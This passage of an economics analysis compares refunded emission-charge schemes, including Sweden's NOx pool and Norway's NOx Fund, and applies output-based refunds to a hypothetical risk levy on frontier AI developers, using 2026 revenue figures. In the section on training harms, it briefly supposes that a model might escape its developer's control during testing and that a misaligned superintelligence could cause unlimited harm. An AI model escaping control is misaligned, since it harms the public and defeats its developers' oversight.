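If the firms were identical, doubling the pool's charge to 8 would reproduce the fixed-rate outcome exactly. Because they differ, the charge has to rise to 8.39, and the pool still leads to slightly higher output and emissions than the fixed rate does, with abatement costs about 5% higher. Fischer calls it paradoxical that output is higher when meeting the standard costs more. This happens because firms choose output based on the cost of an extra unit, including the net charge. Firm 1 spends 12.97 per unit on abatement, but because it is cleaner than average, it gains 5.57 from the scheme on an extra unit. That unit costs it 37.4, compared with 38 under the fixed rate. Firm 2 spends only 5.42 on abatement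 and pays a net charge of 2.33, so its cost falls from 28 to about 27.7.

In the 2003 paper, Fischer writes that the pool will "possibly" raise overall costs, because production might move to the lower-cost firm and offset some of the extra abatement cost. In the 2011 version, she concludes that overall costs do rise. They also rise in the example, because firm 1, which has the higher costs, gains a little market share. The gap between the two firms' marginal costs narrows from 10 to about 9.65 in the example, which contradicts another result in the 2003 paper, that the pool widens this gap when average intensity is the same.

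The differences in the last column are small, and raising the charge recovers most of the welfare that the pool loses. The case for a fixed rate over a pool is therefore much stronger if the regulator has left the pool's charge at marginal damage than if it has raised it.

### Keeping the rate fixed

A fixed refund rate balances the budget only if the regulator predicts average intensity correctly. Suppose it expects an intensity of 7 in the duopoly and sets the rate at 28. The firms still abate to 6, but they produce 47.3 units, so the government collects 1,136 and pays out 1,325.

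The main weakness of the rule is that the government will probably want to correct a shortfall like this. Fischer warns that a fixed subsidy "may not seem so fixed" once firms know that the regulator aims for a balanced budget. Suppose three equal firms each expect the regulator to set next year's rate according to this year's average intensity. Each firm still gets back a third of any extra charge it pays, but a year later. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a charge of 4 is effectively 2.73, only slightly above the 2.67 under a shared pool.

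Less frequent resets can be worse. If the regulator resets the rate every five years based only on emissions in the year before the reset, polluting more in that year raises the refund for the next five. If one of the three firms paid an extra 400 in charges that year, it would get back refunds worth about 577, so it would profit from polluting. It would face the full charge in the other four years.

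The regulator can avoid this by basing the rate on something the firms can't influence, such as engineering estimates or the performance of similar plants abroad. The government would then have to accept the resulting surplus or deficit.

A fixed refund rate also rewards firms for sharing technology, as long as the government doesn't later change the rate. In the earlier example with three firms of 100 units each, a technique that lowers intensity by 1 saves each firm that uses it 400, however many others use it. If all three adopt it, the government is 1,200 short, and if it covers this by cutting the refund by 4 per unit, each firm loses the 400 it had saved. Firms that expect the cut will be as reluctant to share technology as they would be under a pool.

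A related rule fixes the total refund instead of the rate. Under a cap with free permits allocated by output, for example, the total number of permits doesn't depend on any firm's emissions, so a firm that takes the permit price as given faces that price in full. But Fischer notes that large firms receive less of an output subsidy than under a fixed rebate. This is because producing more reduces the number of permits per unit, including for the units the firm already makes. If the three firms share a fixed 7,200, the average refund is 24 per unit, but an extra unit brings a firm only 16. The smaller subsidy is a disadvantage if the refund is meant to offset market power.

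### Raising the charge

A regulator that wants to keep the pool can instead raise the charge. With n equal firms, a charge of t/(1 − 1/n) restores the full incentive. This is 2 times the original charge for two firms, 1.5 times for three and 1.11 times for ten. The higher charge costs the industry only the extra abatement, because the pool returns all the money.

When firms are unequal, the regulator can set the charge at t/(1 − H), where H is the Herfindahl index of pool shares. This restores the average effective charge, weighted by pool share, to t. For the earlier five firms, with pool shares of 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5% and marginal damage of 10, H is 0.275 and the charge should be 13.79. The largest firm then faces an effective charge of 8.28 and the smallest 13.10. The net gain from abatement is 48.75 per unit of output, compared with 45.56 at a charge of 10 and a maximum of 50. Treating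 the five firms as equal would give a charge of 12.5, which is too low because it doesn't account for the largest firm's size.

The regulator could equalize abatement by giving each firm its own charge, t/(1 − hᵢ). The largest of the five firms would pay 16.67 per unit of pollution and the smallest 10.53, and both would face an effective charge of 10. But if the firms are equally clean as a result, the large ones pay more into the pool per unit of output than they get back, so they subsidize the small ones.

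Firm-specific charges also affect how much each firm produces. In the duopoly, the right charges are 7.23 for firm 1 and 8.95 for firm 2, if the firms take these charges as given. Both firms abate to an intensity of 6, so abatement again costs only 8 per unit. But the refund now favours the smaller firm, which has higher production costs, and its share of output rises from 39% to 45%. The average cost of a unit, including abatement, is 32.47, compared with 31.88 under the fixed rate and 32.31 under the common charge of 8.39. In this example, firm-specific charges solve the abatement problem but yield welfare of 946, slightly below the 953 under the higher common charge.

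They would also be hard to administer. If a firm grew from 40% to 50% of the pool, the charge on all its emissions would rise from 16.67 to 20, which would discourage it from growing. Companies could try to lower their charges by dividing their plants among separate legal owners. A large company would probably object, with some justification, to paying more per kilogram of pollution than its competitor.

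### Widening the pool

Sweden avoids these problems by putting several industries in one pool. For three equal firms to face at least 95% of the charge, each could produce no more than 5% of the pool's output, so other participants would have to produce at least 85%.

A wide pool also makes it partly possible to reward firms for sharing technology while keeping the budget balanced. If each of the three firms makes 100 units in a pool of 2,000, a technique that lowers intensity by 1 saves each of them 340 when all three adopt it. The budget still balances because the other participants' refunds fall by 1,020 in total, and those participants may object.

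The regulator has to find a unit of output that suits everyone in the pool. Sweden could use heat from the furnace, which Hagem and colleagues report was agreed to be a fair and objective measure. They suspect that the difficulty of measuring output explains why few other areas have adopted such schemes. A company can manipulate the prices at which its divisions sell to each other if the refund depends on the value of sales, or try to reclassify its products if the refund depends on physical quantities.

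Adding very clean producers would reduce each firm's share of the pool, but it would also deplete the refund, so the Swedish regulator has deliberately excluded producers with no emissions, such as wind farms.

### Using the other firms' intensity

The regulator can also keep a firm's own emissions out of its refund by basing the refund on the average intensity of the other firms. If that average is μ̄₋ᵢ, then

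net payment of firm i = t(μᵢ − μ̄₋ᵢ)qᵢ

The firm's own intensity affects its charge but not its refund, so it faces the full t. In the duopoly, each firm cuts its intensity to 6 and receives a refund of 24 per unit because its rival has done the same. The outcome is the same as under the fixed rate, and the regulator doesn't have to forecast anything.

The budget balances in the duopoly because both firms have the same intensity. It also balances if the firms are equal in size, but otherwise it may not. In the example with intensities of 4, 6 and 8 and a charge of 4, suppose firm A, the cleanest, makes 200 units and the others make 100 each. The charge raises 8,800. Firm A's rivals have an average intensity of 7, so it receives 28 per unit, or 5,600. Firm B receives 2,133 and firm C 1,867. Refunds total 9,600, which leaves the government 800 short. If C were the firm with 200 units, the government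 would have a surplus of 800. The scheme tends to lose money when the large firms are cleaner than the small ones.

This rule also does not reward sharing. With three equal firms, an inventor that uses a technique alone saves 400, but each rival loses 200 because its refund reflects the inventor's cleaner production. If all three use the technique, none of them saves anything. The same is true of a pool with its charge raised to 6. Both rules therefore give a firm the full incentive to adopt a technique but make helping a rival more costly.

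The table compares the rules for the three firms when each makes 100 units. The wide pool is the 2,000-unit pool, assuming its average intensity is also 6. The last three columns show what happens when firms adopt a technique that lowers intensity by 1 and costs nothing to install.

| Rule | Effective charge | Firm A's net gain from an extra unit of output | One adopts: change for adopter | One adopts: change for each rival | All adopt: change for each firm |
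|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pool, charge of 4 | 2.67 | 5.33 | +267 | −133 | 0 |
| Shared pool, charge of 6 | 4 | 8 | +400 | −200 | 0 |
| Fixed rate of 24 | 4 | 8 | +400 | 0 | +400 |
| Fixed total of 7,200 | 4 | 0 | +400 | 0 | +400 |
| Wide pool, charge of 4 | 3.80 | 7.60 | +380 | −20 | +340 |
| Refund from others' intensity | 4 | 12 | +400 | −200 | 0 |

The last rule also gives a clean firm an unusually large reward for expanding, because it compares the firm with an average that leaves out its own clean production. This matters when firms choose their equipment before their output. With two identical Cournot competitors, each unit of intensity that firm 1 removes lowers firm 2's refund by t per unit of output. Following the same steps as for the shared pool, where m is firm 1's marginal cost of abatement, firm 2's output falls by t − m/3 for each unit of intensity removed. Firm 1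 therefore stops when

m = t + t − m/3

which gives m = 1.5t. With a charge of 4, the firms would lower their intensity to 4, when the efficient level is 6. A pool with a doubled charge also overshoots, but only to 1.125t, and a fixed rate doesn't overshoot at all.

Finally, the rule doesn't prevent firms from colluding. If three equal firms agree to pollute more, their refunds rise by as much as their charges, so the extra pollution costs them nothing. With a fixed refund rate, they would pay for it.

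Coria and Mohlin (2017) describe a mechanism with a related purpose that Montero proposed in 2008. The regulator auctions the right to use a common resource and returns part of the revenue in a way that encourages firms to bid what the right is worth to them.

### Refunding abatement spending

Expenditure-based refunding returns emission charges to firms in proportion to what they spend on abatement equipment, rather than how much they produce. Hagem and colleagues compare it with output-based refunding and a plain tax, assuming that every firm is too small to affect the refund. For the same total abatement, the charge is lowest under expenditure-based refunding, higher under a plain tax, and highest under output-based refunding.

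The competitive worked example, with a unit cost of 20 + (10 − μ)²/2, shows how large the differences can be. Suppose the fund pays back a fraction σ of each firm's abatement costs. A firm then bears only 1 − σ of the cost of removing another unit of pollution, so it abates until

−c′(μ) = t/(1 − σ)

Reducing emissions to 288 requires a plain charge of 4 or an output-refunded charge of about 5.54. With spending-based refunds, a charge of about 2.13 is enough, because the revenue pays back 62% of abatement costs.

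The two refund schemes otherwise have the same result here. Both return all the revenue to the industry, so the price covers only production and abatement, and buyers purchase 64.6 units instead of the efficient 48. Hagem and colleagues find that both schemes cut emissions too much through equipment and too little through lower output. The schemes lead to the same output in this example because emissions rise in proportion when a firm expands its production and equipment together. Hagem and colleagues think that emissions will usually rise less than proportionally. Output is then lower under spending-based refunds, and profits and welfare are higher, at least if the industry can't affect the price of its product.

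Output-based refunds can even raise output above what it would be with no policy, if an extra unit of output causes less pollution than the average unit. Hagem and colleagues give the example of a blast furnace, which uses a lot of energy to stay hot however much metal it produces.

Clean and dirty firms are likely to prefer different schemes. A firm that was already clean can end up better off with output-based refunds than it was without a policy. Spending-based refunds leave every firm worse off, because it pays the charge and gets back only part of its abatement costs. But the charge is lower under this scheme, which appeals to dirty firms, especially those about to replace their equipment anyway. A government could also combine the two refunds to aim for particular levels of both output and emissions.

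Norway's NOx Fund is the main real-world example. Much of the country's NOx comes from ships and offshore installations, where continuous measurement seemed unrealistic and output had no obvious common unit. Norway therefore began with a plain tax based on assumed emission rates. After firms complained, the fund offered them a lower charge and used the revenue to support equipment such as catalytic converters. Ships paid NOK 4 per kilogram of NOx, or 27% of the original tax.

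The fund needs to know what abatement costs, but firms have an incentive to exaggerate this cost. Firms may also choose a project because its cost is hard for the fund to check, even if another would reduce emissions more cheaply. Norway limits the problem by covering at most 70% of a measure's cost, according to *Refunded emission payments scheme* (Heimvik, 2020).

Heimvik points out that the fund also ties its support to verified emission cuts, and models a scheme that pays for cuts directly, however firms achieve them. Let E₀ be emissions without a policy and E the target. The charge on remaining emissions is t(1 − E/E₀), and the refund for each unit cut is t·E/E₀. A firm that emits one more unit pays the charge and loses the refund, which add up to t. In the worked example, E₀ is 800 and E is 288, so a charge of 2.56 and a refund of 1.44 have the same effect as a plain charge of 4. The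 charge raises 2.56 × 288 = 737, which exactly covers the refunds for the 512 units cut.

In theory, this makes small firms face the full charge, with a balanced budget and no output subsidy. But the regulator has to know what each firm would have emitted without the policy, and firms gain if it overestimates this baseline. If the baseline rises with a firm's current output, the output subsidy returns. In the example, with a baseline of 10 units of pollution per unit of output, the subsidy would be 14.4 per unit of output.

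The Norwegian fund also depends on the NOx tax, because firms pay into the fund mainly to be exempt from the tax. Skatteetaten's *NOx tax* gives the 2026 rate as NOK 26.94 per kilogram. Bloomberg Tax's *Norway MOF Seeks Comments on Possible Elimination of Nitrogen Oxides Tax* (2026) reports that the finance ministry began consulting in April 2026 on whether to abolish the tax from 2028 or 2030.

Neither of these schemes solves the problem of a few firms sharing a pool. If a firm accounts for a fraction k of the industry's abatement spending, it gets back k of any extra charge it pays. Its extra spending also earns a smaller refund, because that spending increases its share of the fund but not the fund itself. Both incentives are multiplied by 1 − k. With three equal firms, the charge would have to rise from 2.13 to 3.19 to keep the same intensity as in the competitive example, and the fund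 would pay back 92% of abatement costs. With two firms, it would pay back 123%, more than the firms spent, which would be hard to justify. Heimvik's scheme has the same weakness if the refund for each cut adjusts to balance the fund, with k now the firm's share of the industry's cuts. If the regulator fixes that refund in advance, even a large firm faces the full charge, but the government again has to cover any shortfall.

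## What an output refund would subsidise in frontier AI

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. A government could charge them for the risk they impose on others and refund the money to them in proportion to their output. We know of no government that does this, and we haven't found a published proposal for it, although one may exist. The case for or against it therefore rests on theory and on comparisons with pollution charges.

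In a competitive industry, the refund subsidises whatever the regulator counts as output. Sweden counts useful energy, and few people object to having more of that. It is less obvious what an AI levy should count, or whether a government should want more of it.

### Current proposals for taxing AI

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, to share out the costs and gains, and to pay for oversight. In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to finance a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what seems to be the first US tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use.

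Faivre and Cen discuss spending the revenue on displaced workers, artists, regulators and communities near data centres. None of these uses returns the money to developers in proportion to their output. That isn't surprising, because a refund leaves the money with the developers and so gives up two of the three reasons for the tax, leaving only its effect on what developers do.

An early formula for an AI levy came from Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*. As one example of a tax on harmful AI, they suggested

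T = R × M

where R is the revenue an AI system earns and M is a misalignment score between 0 and 1, which measures how far the system's effects depart from what people want. Revenue stands in for the size of the system's impact. A perfectly aligned system would pay nothing, and a completely misaligned one would lose all its revenue. To calculate M, someone would first have to collect data on what people around the world want.

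The formula has no refund, but adding one is easy because R already serves as a measure of output and M as harm per unit. Suppose three developers have revenues of 50, 30 and 20 billion dollars and M scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They pay 5, 6 and 6 billion into a pool of 17 billion, which is 17% of their total revenue. A refund in proportion to revenue returns 8.5, 5.1 and 3.4 billion. After the refund, the best-aligned developer has a net gain of 3.5 billion, and the others have net losses of 0.9 and 2.6 billion.

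Now suppose all three score 1. The original tax would take the whole 100 billion and presumably close the industry, whereas the refunded version would give each developer back what it paid. A refunded levy rewards developers for being safer than average, but it doesn't shrink the industry when the average is very unsafe.

Other proposals would use the money differently. In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Eyal and Arbel propose tax credits for safety research and for consumers who buy safe AI, along with rising penalties for companies that don't comply. The penalties would fund public safety research. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) comes closer to a refund, proposing a tax on each task a company automates because layoffs at one company reduce demand for other companies' products. Returning the revenue to the companies as a lump sum would restore the profits they could have made by cooperating,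 though the paper describes spending it on displaced workers as more natural. The tax would fall on companies that replace workers with AI, not on AI developers, and the lump sum wouldn't depend on output.

### What to count as output

Risk intensity, the expected harm to others per unit of AI output, replaces emission intensity as μ. A developer with output q would pay t·μ·q and receive t·μ̄·q, as in the Swedish scheme. If the regulator could express expected harm in dollars, a plain charge equal to marginal damage would be one dollar per dollar of harm. If it used a score from safety tests, t would have to convert the score into money.

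The regulator would have trouble measuring either. Sweden can measure emissions with an instrument in a chimney, but no instrument can measure the probability that a model will help someone build a weapon. Faivre and Cen consider tax exemptions for systems that do well on safety benchmarks, and warn that firms may pass the test without reducing the underlying risk much. An output refund would have the same weakness, because a developer could lower its payment by improving its score without reducing the harm.

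The regulator also needs a unit of output. The main candidates are tokens, revenue, users and computing power.

| Measure | How a developer could earn a larger refund | What would earn nothing extra |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Longer answers, or splitting text into smaller pieces | Training and research |
| Revenue | Higher prices, if most customers stay | Free use |
| Users | More accounts, including barely active ones | Heavier use by existing customers |
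| Computing power | More calculation for each answer | Doing the same work more efficiently |

Language models read and write text in pieces called tokens, and developers often charge customers by the token. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue for more research on taxing tokens, but acknowledge that tokens are "not a standard unit of measurement". The same sentence can be split into a different number of tokens depending on its language and on the tokenizer, the software that splits it.

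Suppose two developers provide the same service and cause the same harm, and each pays a charge of 10. If refunds are proportional to tokens and one developer's tokenizer produces 25% more of them, that developer gets 11.11 of the 20 in the pool and the other gets 8.89. The refund then moves 1.11 from one to the other for no good reason.

Irwin and colleagues worry that developers would underreport tokens to avoid a token tax, but a refund may lead them to overreport. If the regulator measures total harm separately, every developer gains by inflating its token count. If the regulator instead estimates harm by multiplying the count by a risk score, only developers with below-average scores gain. Irwin and colleagues suggest independent checks on token counts, with a standard rate for each type of model when the checks fail. A standard rate could also limit overreporting under a refund, but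 they describe both methods as unsolved problems, so auditors would currently need access to the models' inner workings.

Tokens from different models may also differ greatly in value. A million tokens might be rough translations from a small model or a month of programming from a frontier model. If both earn the same refund, a developer can collect money raised by charges on risky frontier models by running a cheap, harmless one. Suppose the refund is 3 per million tokens and the small model costs 1 per million to run. The developer could give the text away, or generate text nobody reads, and still make 2 per million. This was less of a risk in Sweden because a megawatt-hour of heat is the same from any boiler and takes a lot of fuel to make.

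Basing the refund on revenue partly solves the problem of comparing models, since customers pay more for tokens that are worth more to them. But a developer that charged twice as much for the same service would get twice the refund per customer, and people who use a free version would not count. A refund on revenue also does less to expand output when developers have market power, because a developer has to lower its price to sell more, which reduces the refund on what it already sells. Large technology companies that use their own models in other products would have to decide how much of their revenue comes from AI, and could choose a figure that suits them.

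The number of users is easy to understand but a poor measure of use. One person may ask for a recipe once a month while another runs automated agents all day.

Computing power is easier to audit. Developers and regulators measure it in FLOPs, the basic arithmetic operations that chips perform. Irwin and colleagues object to a tax on FLOPs using the example of a developer that improves its model to write the same 1,000 tokens with half the FLOPs. The developer's tax falls by half, although the model does the same work for the customer. If refunds were based on FLOPs, the same developer would lose half its refund for becoming more efficient.

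The regulator would also have to decide whether research earns a refund. In the reference case in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a developer uses 50% of its computing power to make models more capable, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety research. A refund on all computing power would give half of the money to research on more capable models, whereas a refund only on tokens sold to customers would not directly subsidise that research.

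If the refund counted only customer use, it would also affect where developers get the computing power for safety research. Suppose the developer in the reference case doubles its safety research from 5% to 10%. If it takes the computing power from customers, it serves them about 11% less and its refund falls by about the same proportion. If it takes the computing power from capabilities research, the refund stays the same. According to the paper, the developer gives up less by taking it from customers if a large enough share of computing power will serve them once the frontier model is finished. Otherwise, some should also come from capabilities research. In either case, a refund on customer use would encourage developers to cut capabilities research.

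### A cap-and-trade proposal that counts computation

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, come closest to proposing an output refund for AI developers. They would give developers free, tradable allowances for the power they use to serve customers, which treats computation as output. They exclude training because they fear that capping it would damage research. They aim to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete, so the scheme prices electricity use rather than the risks of AI.

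Each company receives allowances of

A = O × B × C

where O is the number of FLOPs it uses, B is a benchmark for watts per FLOP, and C is an assistance factor, which can simply be 1. A company whose own power use is E watts per FLOP can run A/E FLOPs on these allowances. If it runs more, it has to buy allowances, and if it runs fewer, it can sell the rest.

Bornstein and Bedi model a company that chooses how many FLOPs, x, to use. More computation improves its model's performance but costs a per FLOP. The company maximises

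−x^(−k) − ax

where k determines how quickly performance improves. Without the scheme, it uses (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) FLOPs. Under the scheme, each FLOP also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold for b, so it uses (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, its use falls from 10 to 7.07. Bornstein and Bedi conclude that the scheme "provably" reduces computation.

But their proof treats the company's allowances as a fixed number, and under their allocation rule the allowances grow with computation. Their model gives a different result once the company takes this into account. (This derivation is ours.) With C = 1, a company that uses x FLOPs gets enough allowances for xB/E, so it sells x(B/E − 1), or buys if that number is negative. Each FLOP then costs it a + b(1 − B/E), and with k = 1 it uses

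x = 1/√(a + b(1 − B/E))

For a company at the benchmark, B/E is 1 and the allowance price cancels out, so it uses 10, as it would with no scheme. A company that needs 20% less power per FLOP than the benchmark has a B/E of 1.25. Its cost per FLOP falls from 0.01 to 0.0075, and its use rises to about 11.5.

| Company's power use per FLOP | No scheme | Fixed allowances | Allowances grow with use at once | Allowances follow a two-year average |
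|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% below the benchmark | 10 | 7.07 | 11.5 | 10.9 |
| At the benchmark | 10 | 7.07 | 10 | 9.7 |
| 20% above the benchmark | 10 | 7.07 | 9.3 | 9.0 |

The last column allows for a delay. Bornstein and Bedi mention that the European Union bases allowances on a two-year rolling average of output. If the average covers the previous two years, an extra FLOP today earns half an allowance next year and half the year after. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the two halves together are worth 93% of an immediate allowance. The delay therefore weakens the subsidy a little, but a company that plans two years ahead would still use far more computation than the theorem predicts.

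These figures assume the same price per FLOP for every company, but companies would probably trade allowances for power. At a single price for power, the efficient company's use would rise to about 11.2 instead of 11.5. The allowance price also can't stay at 0.01 if every company beats the benchmark, because they would all want to sell. It would fall to zero, and they would all go back to using 10.

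The scheme could still save electricity by encouraging companies to become more efficient. If a company that starts at the benchmark cuts its power use per FLOP by 20%, it would use 20% less power for the same number of FLOPs. But in the model it also runs about 15% more FLOPs, so it saves only about 8%. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies improve, and think this will reduce the number of FLOPs. In the model, a lower benchmark reduces FLOPs only at companies that fail to keep up with it.

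A regulator can adjust the subsidy through the assistance factor, C, which works like the fraction of revenue that a government refunds. If C is 0.5, a company at the benchmark gets allowances for half of its FLOPs and uses about 8.2. A regulator that wanted less computation could lower C or give each company a fixed number of allowances, as the theorem assumes.

### Reasons to preserve scale

An output refund makes the most sense for harms that arise from individual uses of a model, such as bad medical advice or a fraudulent message. If a developer halves the rate of such outputs, it halves the harm from a given amount of use. The charge gives the developer a reason to reduce that rate, while the refund lets customers keep most of their use.

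This alone doesn't justify a refund because, as with pollution, a refund improves on a plain charge only if something else is holding use below the efficient level.

Market power is one possibility. Suppose developers sell a million tokens for $10, each million costs them $6 to provide, and the harm that remains after all worthwhile safety work is $5. The markup is then $4, or 80% of the harm. By the earlier rule for straight-line demand, a full refund is better than none when the markup is more than half the remaining harm, as long as the charge is high enough to produce the right amount of safety work. With harm of $20, the markup would be only 20% of it and a plain charge would be better. (The rule uses the markup at the efficient level of output, so today's prices are only a rough guide.)

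Even a developer that makes no unusual profit has to charge more than the cost of serving a customer to recover the cost of training its models. Some people who would pay enough to cover the electricity and chips they'd use therefore go without. But if a developer sells below the cost of serving its customers to attract them, they already use too much.

AI could also benefit people who don't pay for it, for instance through scientific discoveries. Faivre and Cen take seriously the concern that a tax would slow adoption and productivity growth. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a related trade-off in a model of AI providers and the firms that buy access to their systems. Fines increase safety investment but reduce profits from adopting AI, which might slow adoption. Subsidies increase both safety investment and profits but cost the government money.

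An output refund looks attractive by comparison because the charge pays for the subsidy, but the paper doesn't analyse refunds. In its model, firms that buy AI bear some of the costs when it goes wrong, so they will pay more for a safer system. The levy should therefore cover only harm to other people, since otherwise developers would pay twice for the same risk.

The strongest practical reason to preserve scale may be that customers could move to developers outside the scheme. Bornstein and Bedi use "AI leakage" for a related problem, in which AI companies themselves relocate to avoid paying for allowances. Customers can also run freely available models on their own computers, and Irwin and colleagues see no ready way to tax that use. If those models have weaker safeguards, a levy that drives customers towards them could increase total harm.

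The earlier formula for incomplete coverage gives the right subsidy. Suppose each unit of use that regulated developers lose leads to half a unit on unregulated models, which cause harm of 8 per unit. Keeping a unit with the regulated developers then avoids harm of 4, so the right subsidy is 4 per unit. If the unregulated models cause harm of only 2 per unit, the right subsidy is 1. The refund depends on the average risk of the regulated developers, so it would match the right subsidy only by chance.

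Governments may also want their own developers to operate on a large scale for national security. Bornstein and Bedi discuss this view and note that the White House treats global dominance in AI as a security imperative. A government that holds this view would probably accept a refunded levy more readily than one without a refund, whatever economists say about the efficient amount of use.

### Reasons not to preserve it

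The comparison with pollution fails when the harm comes from training a dangerous model, regardless of how many people use it afterwards. Someone might steal the model, or it might escape its developer's control during testing. Faivre and Cen distinguish harms that grow with use from harms tied to production, which can arise simply because a developer is training a large model. They suggest taxing production harms close to the source, especially when the damage is hard to reverse.

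Suppose training a model creates expected harm of 900 and using it adds none. The developer expects to sell 200 units and make a profit of 500 before any charge, mostly by taking customers from models that serve them about as well, so society would be better off without the model. A charge of 900 without a refund turns the profit into a loss of 400, and the developer doesn't train the model. With a refund of 3 per unit sold, the developer gets 600 back, makes a profit of 200 and trains it.

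The developer can also appear safer by selling more. If its sales rise from 200 units to 300, its risk intensity falls from 4.5 to 3, the average implied by the refund. Its net payment falls from 300 to zero, although the model is as dangerous as before. A power station can't do this, because it emits more pollution when it generates more electricity.

Extreme risks make the problem worse. Konya and colleagues applied their formula only to systems short of superintelligence, because a misaligned superintelligence might cause unlimited harm. They also considered a licence that would make releasing a dangerous system illegal. Even for smaller risks, Faivre and Cen point out that nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe with much confidence. A charge set far too low does little to deter dangerous training, and a refund would weaken that deterrent further.

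The other objection is that competition may already push developers to grow too fast. When a developer spends money to attract a rival's customers, its gain is partly the rival's loss, so the spending can be profitable even if it does little for society. Suppose a new customer is worth 10 a year to a developer and imposes risk worth 3 on others. A charge equal to that risk, without a refund, reduces the value of winning the customer to 7. With a refund, a developer with average risk intensity still gains 10, so the levy does not reduce its incentive to compete for customers.

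*The AI Layoff Trap* describes a similar race among companies that automate. If AI produces more per task than a person, each company hopes to gain market share by automating faster, but the gains cancel out when they all do it. Refunding an automation tax in proportion to output would make this worse. Suppose there are many companies, the tax is 4 per automated task, half of all tasks are automated, and AI produces 50% more per task than a person. Refunding all the revenue gives 1.6 per unit of output. Automating another task adds half a unit and earns a refund of 0.8, so the effective tax falls to 3.2, whereas a lump-sum rebate would leave it at 4.

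A refund shifts customers to safer developers, but a plain charge does so equally well. In a competitive industry, two developers whose risk intensities differ by 2 face net charges that differ by 2t per unit under either policy. The refund changes only the overall level of charges.

A refund for serving customers might slow the development of dangerous models in the short run, when the supply of chips is limited, because it encourages developers to move computing power away from research. Over a few years, though, we would expect the refund to increase spending on research, because a better model attracts more customers and the refund makes those customers more valuable. We have found nothing that measures the size of either effect.

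A government could instead refund the charge on harm from everyday use and keep the charge on harm from training, perhaps to pay for oversight. The developer in the example would then owe 900 however much it sold, so it wouldn't train the model. The government would have to decide what counts as training. Faivre and Cen warn that a broad definition could discourage companies from usefully adapting existing models, while a threshold based on size would encourage developers to stay just below it.

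## How a few AI developers would respond to a shared pool

OpenAI and Anthropic would probably be the largest members of a refund pool for frontier AI developers. Nobody has run such a scheme, so we can only apply the earlier formulas to recent sales figures and hypothetical pool shares. Here t is the levy per unit of expected harm, and safety work takes the place of abatement.

### How concentrated the pool would be

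Suppose five developers have 40, 40, 10, 5 and 5% of the pool. Their effective charges are 60, 60, 90, 95 and 95% of t, and the average, weighted by pool share, is 66.5%. If the levy is $1 for each dollar of expected harm, each of the two largest developers saves 60 cents for each dollar of expected harm it prevents.

The real shares depend on what the regulator counts. Anthropic reported annualised revenue (the run rate, or recent sales extrapolated to a full year) of about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Press reports in September put OpenAI's figure near $70 billion, but The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) gives almost $50 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026)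 still puts it at about $50 billion at the end of November.

Most of the gap between OpenAI's two figures comes from accounting. Anthropic counts sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon, and OpenAI normally doesn't. A source quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) said the higher figure, given there as $68 billion, included gross revenue from partnerships so that investors could compare the two companies.

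We found no comparable figures for Google, Meta or xAI. In the table, we assume that they have 10%, 5% and 5% of the pool, and we divide the other 80% between Anthropic and OpenAI in several ways. In the last row, we also assume that cloud companies still account for half of Anthropic's revenue, as they did last year.

| Basis for dividing the 80% | Anthropic's pool share | OpenAI's pool share | Anthropic's effective charge | OpenAI's effective charge | Average, all five |
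|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 40% | 40% | 60% of t | 60% of t | 66.5% of t |
| Start of 2026, as reported ($9bn and $20bn) | 25% | 55% | 75% | 45% | 61.9% |
| Autumn 2026, as reported ($81bn and $50bn) | 49% | 31% | 51% | 69% | 64.7% |
| Autumn 2026, partner sales included for both ($81bn and $68bn) | 43% | 37% | 57% | 63% | 66.3% |
| Autumn 2026, cloud sales excluded for both (about $41bn and $50bn) | 36% | 44% | 64% | 56% | 66.1% |

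The accounting rule hardly changes the average, but it determines which of the two companies faces the weaker charge. Using booked revenue instead of run rates only raises Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined total from 62% to 63%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* cites an unnamed source for OpenAI's $10 billion.

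The assumption about the other three developers matters more. If they were too small to count, the average effective charge would be about 47% of t on the reported autumn figures. If all five developers were the same size, it would be 80%.

Shares can also change quickly. OpenAI's effective charge in the table rises from 45 to 69% of t within a year, although the levy stays the same. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027, so the order could change again. A developer considering safety work that takes several years would have to guess its future share of the pool, and one that expected its share to grow would have less reason to invest.

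Basing refunds on user numbers could concentrate the pool further. An analyst quoted in *AI產業版圖洗牌？* (余, 2026) said OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users in April. We have no comparable figures for its rivals, but if OpenAI had 70% of the users in the pool, it would get back 70% of what it paid in and so face only 30% of the levy.

We also found no figures for the computing power each developer uses, only for what they have promised to buy. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists commitments of $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI, which would split the pool almost exactly as the $81 billion and $68 billion do. But PYMNTS puts Anthropic's infrastructure commitments at "at least $518 billion", which would make OpenAI the larger. 余 reports that OpenAI had announced $1.4 trillion of commitments and then reportedly told investors it planned to spend $600 billion by 2030. A refund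 based on these commitments would reward developers for announcing them.

### Cloud companies' stakes in developers

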